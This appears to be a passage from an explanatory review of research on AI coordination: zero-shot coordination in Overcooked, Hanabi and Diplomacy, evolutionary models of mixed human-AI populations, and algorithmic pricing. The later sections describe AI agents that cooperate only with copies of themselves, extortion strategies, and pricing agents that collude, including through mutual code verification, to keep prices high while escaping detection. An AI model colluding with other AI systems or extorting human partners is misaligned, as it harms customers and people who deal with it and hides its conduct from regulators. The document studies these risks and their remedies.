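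The players fail because they have not played together before and don't settle on the same equilibrium. Defection is not the cause, since neither player in this game can gain at the other's expense. Researchers call the task zero-shot coordination, in which agents that different designers trained separately must work together without practice. They usually measure it with cross-play, the score when agents from separate training runs play together, and compare this with each agent's score when it plays with its own copy.

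### Overcooked and unfamiliar partners

Much of the early evidence comes from Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. One agent learned by playing with this imitation. Others learned through self-play, with copies of themselves, or in a population of agents that trained together. Sixty people each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two kitchens.

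Some of the self-play agents' habits were easy to see. In one kitchen they used only the upper of two pots, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the lower one. In another they would only walk around the counter in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. An unexpected move in a shared kitchen hurts both players, whereas in chess an opponent's unexpected move is usually a mistake that helps the agent.

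*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) later found that most of the failure in one of these kitchens came from situations the agents had never seen, such as a plate on an unusual counter. The researchers trained ten self-play agents in each of the same kitchens. In this one, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with each other. The researchers then trained agents that started their practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still practiced only with its own copy, so the agents could not have agreed on a convention, but they scored 140 with each other.

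Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation but thought it unlikely, because planning algorithms that can handle any situation also did worse with their human model. Gessler and colleagues measured only how well agents played with each other, so people's conventions may still have mattered in the 2019 study.

Either explanation supports training agents with varied partners. An agent that has seen a task done many ways is less likely to get stuck, and it has a reason to watch its partner and adapt. Such training can't help in a single round of the lever game, where there is no earlier move to watch, but over several rounds an agent could learn to copy its partner's last lever. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with deliberately different partners played one Overcooked kitchen with 25 people. It was the only agent tested that beat 3.25,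 the average score when people played with a human expert.

The result depends on which partners the designers think of, as it did for shapers in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen that also has tomatoes. The agent's training partners had all aimed for the highest score, which meant making onion soup. When a person preferred to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

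### Hanabi and arbitrary choices

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or number and try to play the cards in the right order, for up to 25 points. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but 2.52 with each other, because they had learned different meanings for the same hints. For example, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took it to mean "play your second card".

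Other-play, the researchers' remedy, renames the colours at random for each player in every training game. A rule such as "a blue hint means discard" stops working because the partner may see the same cards as red. Only rules that do not depend on which colour is which still work. Self-play maximises J(π, π), the score when policy π is paired with itself, while other-play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, pulling one of the nine equal levers scores 1/9 by this measure, and pulling the odd one out scores 0.9.

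Other-play raised the cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a second training task, in which agents predicted which of their cards were playable, raised it to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, which poorly predicted its score with people.

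Other-play removes only the symmetries that designers know about, and some private conventions survive it. One agent in the study used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Two policies can also be equally good. Suppose two players face two identical levers twice and happen to match the first time. Both could then repeat their choice, or both could switch. Either plan works however the levers are labelled, but an agent that had learned to repeat would fail to match one that had learned to switch. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) therefore adds a rule for breaking such ties.

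### Diplomacy and the pull of human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and need temporary allies to make much progress. In the version researchers use most, players cannot talk, and an order to support an ally works only if it exactly matches the ally's move. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. It beat top human players in a two-player variant, where there is nobody to ally with. In the full game, a player as good as the other six would score 14.3 per cent.

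| One player | The six others | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot, which learned from human games | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |

DORA did very well among its own copies but below average among human-like players. It did even worse among agents trained by the same method, which suggests that each training run produced its own way of forming alliances.

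A year later, several of the same researchers built Diplodocus, an agent that pays a penalty for straying from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate people. Their planning method then maximises

expected payoff − λ × (distance from the imitation policy),

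where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For fixed estimates of what each move is worth, the best policy chooses a move with probability proportional to

(probability that a person would choose it) × e^(value of the move/λ).

Suppose people choose one move 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. If the moves are equally good, the agent chooses them as often as people do. If the rarer move is worth 1 more, the agent chooses it 23 per cent of the time when λ is 1, and almost always when λ is 0.1. With the penalty, the agent therefore favours the human convention when two conventions are equally good, but departs from it when the other is sufficiently better.

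Diplodocus models the other players as having a range of λ values but uses a very low one itself, so it can predict human-like play without imitating it closely. In 200 games, each with one agent and six humans from a pool of 62, two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent, while DORA averaged 13. An agent that had learned the best response to the imitation network scored 23 per cent, within the margin of error of Diplodocus's scores. The players knew that one of them was an AI but not which one, so they couldn't have singled it out for worse treatment.

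### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Gessler and colleagues found the coordination failures in the original Overcooked too easy to fix, so they designed new kitchens with hidden recipes. Some of these kitchens require players to form a convention as they play. In one of them, self-play agents averaged 145 points with their own copies but −81 when paired with different self-play agents (cross-play). Practising from unfamiliar situations raised the cross-play score to only −55, and other-play raised it to only −3.

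In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built simulated human partners for Hanabi because tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. They trained these bots on more than 147,000 games from a website for Hanabi players, then improved them through self-play with a penalty like the one in Diplodocus.

Language models have since produced better results. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked models to write programs that play these games. Each model had up to two hours to test its program against a copy and revise it, and was told to make it work with programs that others had written independently. In the kitchen where self-play agents had scored −81 with each other, separately written programs averaged 155 when GPT-6 Astra wrote them and 172 when Claude Fable 5.1 did. Programs by different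 models also worked well together.

The Hanabi results show how coordinating with other machines can differ from coordinating with human-like players. Scores are out of 25, and a team that loses all its lives gets 0, which is a stricter rule than in the 2020 experiment.

| Agent | With its own copy | With separately trained versions | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows players' written conventions |
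|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, with the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of self-play and a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first agent's score barely fell when it played with separately trained versions of itself, but it fell by more than half with the bots trained on human games. Off-belief learning makes agents interpret each move as if it came from a fixed reference policy, which discourages private meanings. Giving Claude the conventions in writing helped it a lot when it played with the bot that follows them, but not with the bots trained on human games. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that real players mix and adapt these conventions, and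 that Claude had received only the most basic set.

The hybrid did best with both kinds of human-like partner. It is a neural network trained through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program written to follow the conventions. Diplodocus uses the same idea, but with an imitation network instead of a program.

More capable models can still form private conventions. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise their score with copies of themselves, stronger models scored higher but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The same ability produced either private conventions or widely compatible programs, depending on the instruction.

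The models may have coordinated partly because they all learned from human text. But they were probably not just recalling solutions, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked kitchens and the models also did well in two new ones. No people took part, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the models can coordinate safely or effectively with humans.

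### How much a newcomer has to observe

In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) studied theoretically how much an agent must see of a group before it can work with its members. In their example, an AI system assists surgeons in a hospital. In each operation, the AI and the surgeon each choose a fast, balanced or cautious pace, and each surgeon has private preferences that depend on experience. In the theory, a population is "socially intelligent" if its members meet two conditions.

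- **Consistency:** whoever the partner is, a member's average payoff is nearly as high as the best single action would have earned against the moves the partner actually made.
- **Compatibility:** any two members very probably do about as well as in an efficient Nash equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without making the other worse off.

Even when both conditions hold, a newcomer that has observed nothing cannot be sure of cooperating, because the members' conventions may be arbitrary. If only one condition holds, observation may not be enough. Members who are only consistent may have settled into a bad outcome with each other, so the newcomer cannot learn a better one by watching them. If the members are only compatible, they may open with a kind of handshake and permanently refuse to cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong, so the newcomer would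 have to imitate them perfectly.

When both conditions hold, the newcomer can use a strategy called imitate-then-commit. It copies the members' behaviour for the first few rounds, which gives the pair time to find a good way of working together. It then picks one of the partner's moves at random, weighted by how often the partner made it. From then on, it plays the mix of moves it had used in the rounds where the partner made that move. A consistent partner will adapt to this fixed mix, and on average can do at least as well as before.

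The newcomer needs to observe fewer past games because it imitates only the opening. With N possible actions and t rounds of imitation, the number of games needed grows roughly as N²⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾. For three working speeds and three operations, this factor is 3⁸, or 6,561. Imitating a surgeon through all of 20 operations would make it 3⁴², or about 10²⁰. These are worst-case guarantees, and real groups may be much easier to learn from. In their 2024 preprint, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe the committed strategy as "coercive". Like opponent shaping, it relies on a partner who adapts, but it is meant to protect the partner's payoff.

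The theory does not extend to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people who always cooperate are not consistent by the definition above, because each would have earned more by defecting against the same moves. Mutual defection is the only outcome that meets both conditions, so the theory would count it as successful cooperation. An agent could meet this standard and still treat a person much worse than tit for tat would.

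Records of people working together may also be a poor guide to how they will treat a machine. In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) imagine an office assistant that allocates work unfairly so often that staff stop telling it about their personal constraints. If nobody had treated a human colleague that way, the training data would contain no example of how the assistant should respond. The optimizer that Blonski and colleagues tested had a similar problem.

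### What the remedies cost

All these remedies make an agent easier for people to work with by making it more like them, or at least less idiosyncratic, and the agent may lose what made its strategy distinctive. In the lever game, it scores 0.1 less per round with a copy. In Hanabi, the loss can be close to zero, since other-play lowered the score with a copy only from 23.97 to 23.93. When many conventions are equally good, an agent loses little by adopting one that people can follow.

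Staying close to human play could be a greater disadvantage when the best strategy has no human precedent. Under the penalty in Diplodocus, a move that the imitation network gives zero probability stays at zero, however good it is. Records of human play would hardly contain cooperation based on a proof about the partner's code or on the partner being a near-copy. An agent that stayed very close to those records would give up these methods even with partners that could use them.

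An agent could instead use a private convention with its copies and a human one with everyone else, but it would have to know which kind of partner it had. Suppose it cannot tell, and a share r of its partners are copies while the rest pull the 0.9 lever. The agent and its copies average r if they use a private lever and 0.9 if they also pull the 0.9 lever, so the private convention scores higher only if more than 90 per cent of partners are copies.

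## Populations of people and machines over time

The share of an agent's partners that are copies of it usually changes over time, because companies deploy more of the agents that earn well and people give up habits that cost them money. A way of cooperating can work well while it is rare and badly once it is common, or the reverse.

### Stability and imitation

Models of changing populations usually assume that people occasionally compare their payoff with someone else's and may copy that person's strategy. In a common version, the chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other person earns and β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. If the other person earns 2 more, the chance is about 55 per cent when β is 0.1 and over 99 per cent when β is 2.5. When β is 0, the chance is 50 per cent whatever the payoffs.

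A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, a small group that tries anything else does worse. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) uses the biologist John Maynard Smith's test, under which a stable strategy earns more against itself than any newcomer earns against it. If those payoffs are equal, the strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself.

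In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma between people, always defecting passes this test because a defector earns 1 against another defector, while a cooperator earns 0. It fails once code-reading agents join the population. They also earn 1 against a defector, but they earn 3 against each other, while a defector earns only 1 against them.

### Agents that cooperate only with each other

Suppose a share x of a population are agents that read code, cooperate with each other, and defect on everyone else. The rest are people, and randomly matched pairs play many rounds together. The agents get 3 per round from each other, 1 from people who always defect, and about 1 from people who play tit for tat, because those people lose the first round and then defect. Either way, the agents average about 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x per round.

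| Share of agents | Agents earn | People who always defect earn | People who reciprocate earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 + 2x | 1 | 3 − 2x |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1 | 1.2 |

In a population of people who always defect, the agents do better than the people no matter how few agents there are, as DupocBot did against DefectBot. This doesn't harm the people, since each would have earned 1 without the agents.

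Among people who reciprocate, the agents earn less than the people until agents make up half of the population. Below that share, the agents' owners would do better to switch to tit for tat, and above it, a person would do better to hand their moves to an agent. A population of reciprocating people and a population of agents are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on the initial share of agents.

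If agents make up a share x of the population, each reciprocating person earns 3 − 2x per round, compared with 3 in a population without agents. When the two groups are equal in size, everyone averages 2 instead of 3. If the agents take over completely, the average returns to 3, but anyone who still plays for themselves earns 1.

Shorter meetings help the agents, because the payoff of 5 they get in the first round counts for more. With a discount factor of 0.9, they pull ahead once they make up about 43 per cent of the population. With a discount factor below 1/2, they are ahead however small their share.

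The agents also make it harder for people to keep reciprocating with each other. Tit for tat does better than always defecting only when the share of reciprocators is above a minimum, and these agents count as defectors.

In long meetings, owners have little reason to want their agents to be exclusive in this way. An agent that read code where it could and played tit for tat where it couldn't would earn about 3 from both reciprocating people and agents that accepted its code. Exclusive agents earn little more than 1 while they are rare.

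### What stops extortion from spreading

Extortioners, who take most of the gain from their partner's cooperation, have the opposite problem. They do well while rare. The three-to-one extortioner earns 3.73 against a steady cooperator, who gets 1.91. But as extortioners spread, they meet each other more often, and in those meetings they earn only 1. With these payoffs, they stop gaining on the cooperators at four-ninths of the population. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) describes a stable mixture of this kind. Everyone in it averages about 2.5, so the extortioners also end up worse off.

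If people play tit for tat instead of giving in, the extortioners earn 1 from them as well and die out.

Adami and Hintze tested a related strategy that holds any partner's average score to 2. They matched it against "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The controlling strategy won every match, by about 2.45 to 2, but went extinct in their simulations because players of win-stay, lose-shift earned 3 with each other. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports that generous strategies can replace most of the others in an evolving population, and that extortion succeeds only in very small ones.

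*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) describes an exception. Extortion can last when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. The side that adapts more slowly gains more, since the other side is left to do the adjusting. In one simulation, the slower side ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus. A company would be in a similar position if its AI sales agents dealt only with customers and it seldom changed their strategy. But the simulated partners adapted only to payoffs, whereas many people in the laboratory refused to give in.

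The other limit on extortion disappears when players can recognise their own kind. Adami and Hintze considered players who hold outsiders to a score of 2 but cooperate with anyone carrying the same tag. Once these players make up more than 20 per cent of the population, they drive out unconditional defectors. The threshold rises to 69 per cent if the defectors can also recognise and cooperate with each other.

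The same change makes the three-to-one extortioner far more dangerous. If extortioners can identify and cooperate with each other, they earn 3 among themselves and 3.73 from people who give in, so they earn more than those people whatever the mix of the two in the population. People who reciprocate would be better protected, because extortioners would get only 1 from them. The table above shows this second case, where the tipping point is one half.

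Adami and Hintze expected any advantage from recognition to be short-lived, because others can copy the tag or learn to recognise each other. An advantage based on code could last longer, because a person cannot pass for a program whose code the other side checks.

### Models with simulated people

Researchers have also asked how AI agents might make a whole population more cooperative. The "humans" in the five models below are simulated, and the results follow from assumptions about whom they copy.

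*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) placed up to 100 AI agents among 100 simulated people playing single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. "Samaritan" agents cooperated with everyone, while "discriminatory" agents cooperated only with cooperators, whom they recognised without error. Samaritans produced more cooperation when β was 0.1, and discriminatory agents produced more when β was 2.5.

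Samaritans, which always cooperate, make defection more attractive, since a defector gets 5 from them and a cooperator gets 3. They help only because people can copy them and they never change their behaviour. If payoffs had no effect on copying, people would drift towards cooperation simply because part of the population always cooperates.

A cooperator gets a payoff of 3 from a discriminatory agent, while a defector gets 1. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is the better choice for everyone once these agents make up more than half of the population. Booker and colleagues describe a low β as a slow-moving society, though strictly it means that people give payoffs little weight when they decide whom to copy.

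*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulates a game in which each member of a group of five can put 1 into a pot, which grows by a factor of r before the five share it equally. A contributor gets back r/5 of their own money, so contributing pays only when r is above 5. Agents that always contributed did not change this threshold, because the return on a person's own contribution stayed the same. The agents also had no effect as role models, because the simulated people copied only each other.

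Letting players control the agents did not help either. The players made the agents contribute but kept their own money. Michigan State University's *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a press release on the version published in *npj Complexity*, says this made the situation worse. In the preprint, the level of r at which players themselves began to cooperate did not change.

Agents that mirrored a player lowered the threshold. Suppose two of the other four group members are agents that do whatever the player does. By contributing 1, the player puts 3 into the pot and gets 3r/5 back, so contributing pays once r is above 5/3. With k other members, of whom a share ρ are mirroring agents, the threshold is

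(k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

The formula assumes that in each game the agents mirror one central player and only that player's payoff counts. In a real group with several people, an agent would have to choose whom to mirror, and people might not notice its response if they saw only the group's total, as they did in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues.

In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) simulated people who used reputation to decide whom to help and who held private opinions of one another. When two people disagreed about whether someone deserved help, a refusal that one thought justified looked selfish to the other and damaged the refuser's reputation. This kept cooperation near zero under three of the four social norms they tested, even when the recipient gained three times what the helper gave up.

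They then added a single agent with a fixed strategy of helping only those it considered good. Because it judged people from its own dealings with them, it could tell cooperators from defectors more reliably, and its interactions widened the gap between the two groups' reputations. Under a lenient norm, where the only bad act is refusing to help a good person, cooperation was high even when only a small share of meetings involved the agent. Under two other norms, cooperation rose sharply only after the agent took part in many more meetings.

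Under one norm, simulated people cooperated more after the discriminating agent arrived even though they disagreed more about reputations, so the agent did not have to create agreement to raise cooperation. An agent that helped everyone lowered cooperation under two of the norms. When people met the discriminating agent often, most of them stopped judging others and helped everyone, leaving the agent to refuse help to defectors. Such a population would probably be easy to exploit if someone removed the agent.

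Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, used the Ultimatum Game, where a proposer offers part of a sum and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. Proposers could offer half or a tenth. At a β of 0.1, one AI receiver that refused low offers was enough to make both sides fair. At a β of 100, it took about 58 such agents alongside 100 simulated receivers, and AI proposers that always offered half had no effect. Refusing a low offer costs the proposer money, but offering half to every receiver gives receivers no reason to hold out for more.

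A third kind of agent offered half only to receivers who would refuse anything less. This rewarded people for insisting on a fair share, and it required fewer agents. But the agent gave only a tenth to anyone who would settle for a tenth. A designer might accept that for the good of the population, though it treats undemanding people poorly.

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) simulated people who played only with their neighbours in a network. Cooperation peaked when bots occupied roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the positions. Bots that returned cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection worked best, but even neutral bots, which gave nothing to anyone, helped. They separated people from some of their neighbours, which protected groups of cooperators from defectors. With too many bots, cooperators had too few human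 neighbours who could copy them.

According to the formulas, when people have four neighbours and help is worth 3.5 times its cost, cooperation becomes more common than defection only once there are about 5 per cent reciprocating bots, or 17 per cent neutral ones.

| Model | Can simulated people copy the agents? | Agents that are kind to everyone | Agents that respond to what people do |
|---|---|---|---|
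| Booker and colleagues | Only the Samaritans | Work better when payoffs matter little | Work better when payoffs matter a lot |
| Hintze and Adami | No | No change in the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| Pires and Santos | No | Lower cooperation under two norms | Raise cooperation under all four norms |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | Fail when payoffs matter a lot | Work, but strict receivers must be numerous when payoffs matter a lot |
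| Fu and colleagues | Not in the main model | Not part of the main model | Work up to an intermediate share |

Agents that responded to people's behaviour promoted cooperation or fairness in all five models. The results for unconditional kindness depend on β, as *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* also notes, and on whether people copy machines at all. The exact results of Fu and colleagues hold only when payoffs barely affect imitation, so the best share of bots could differ in a population where payoffs affect it strongly.

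Three of the models also avoid the main difficulty with people by assuming that the agents know what a person will do or accept. These are the models with Booker and colleagues' responsive agents, Hintze and Adami's mirroring agents, and Song and colleagues' discriminating proposers. A real agent would have to wait for the person's move or rely on their record. In several laboratory experiments, people were also reluctant to reciprocate with machines. The simulated people lack this reluctance, which would weaken the effect of agents that return cooperation.

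### Cooperation that outsiders pay for

Cooperation between sellers often harms their customers, but all these models count more cooperation as an improvement. Two shops that compete on price, for example, are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other shop.

Algorithms can learn to keep prices high without instructions to collude. Many experiments use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of how much it expects each action to earn in each situation and updates the table after every round. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits Calvano and colleagues with showing in 2020 that such agents can learn to charge more than the competitive price. When one agent undercuts, prices fall for a while and then climb back, which makes undercutting unprofitable. For evidence from real markets, *Who Leads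 and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

Algorithms do not necessarily collude more readily than people. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learning agents with pairs of people in 12 versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, varying the discount factor and the reward for mutual cooperation. With standard settings, people cooperated more in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one version with a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms less than 1 per cent.

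Algorithms cooperated more than people only under favourable conditions. Those that tried out many more random moves during training cooperated slightly more than people when the discount factor was 0.95 and the reward was at one of its two higher levels. Kasberger and colleagues also cite a market experiment in which algorithms could collude more than people.

People mostly cooperated by using tit for tat and grim trigger. The algorithms also used tit for tat, but they often used win-stay, lose-shift, which people rarely play, and a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. When the researchers trained the algorithms with changing partners in larger groups, that last strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common. An investigator who looked only for human patterns of punishment could therefore miss some of the algorithms' patterns.

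How similar sellers are seems to matter more than whether they are machines. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models set prices over many rounds. They see their own sales and profits, and usually their rivals' past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
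| One with less market data | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent | 2% or 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The lower figure for the Q-learning pair is for an agent that had stopped learning. Differences in aims, information and type of algorithm protected customers, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

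These sellers could not read each other's code. If they could, they would no longer need patience or a long relationship to keep prices high. Two sellers running DupocBot could do it even in a one-off sale, such as a single large contract, and neither would risk much by adopting DupocBot. Near-copies that reason from their similarity could also keep prices high, and sellers might become near-copies by buying the same pricing model.

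A person who runs a shop cannot join such a pact because they have no code to show and no reliable similarity score. This is good for customers, because the programs would compete with the shop as usual, much as margins in Germany stayed down where only one station had the software. But the shopkeeper, like the people in the worked example, earns 1 while the programs earn 3 from each other elsewhere. The obvious solution for the shopkeeper is to let a program set prices too, but customers then lose their protection.

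Such pacts would also be harder to detect. Sellers who collude through repeated interaction may leave traces, such as price wars after someone undercuts. Programs that have verified each other's code can collude without price wars or messages and charge high prices from the first sale, which an outside observer could mistake for a sign of high costs.

An authority with access to the programs would have better evidence, because DupocBot's code contains the condition that it cooperates only if its rival does. Cooperation based on similarity may not require such a line of code. Each seller's model could privately infer that a rival built the same way will also keep its price high, without checking what the rival does.

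Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging a variety of algorithms and restricting data sharing between competitors. They also found that language models respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Using a variety of algorithms would make it harder for programs to collude on the basis of similarity. It would do less to stop collusion between programs that read each other's code, because two differently written programs can still each prove that the other will cooperate. To prevent that, competitors would have to hide their pricing code from each other while letting the authority read it.
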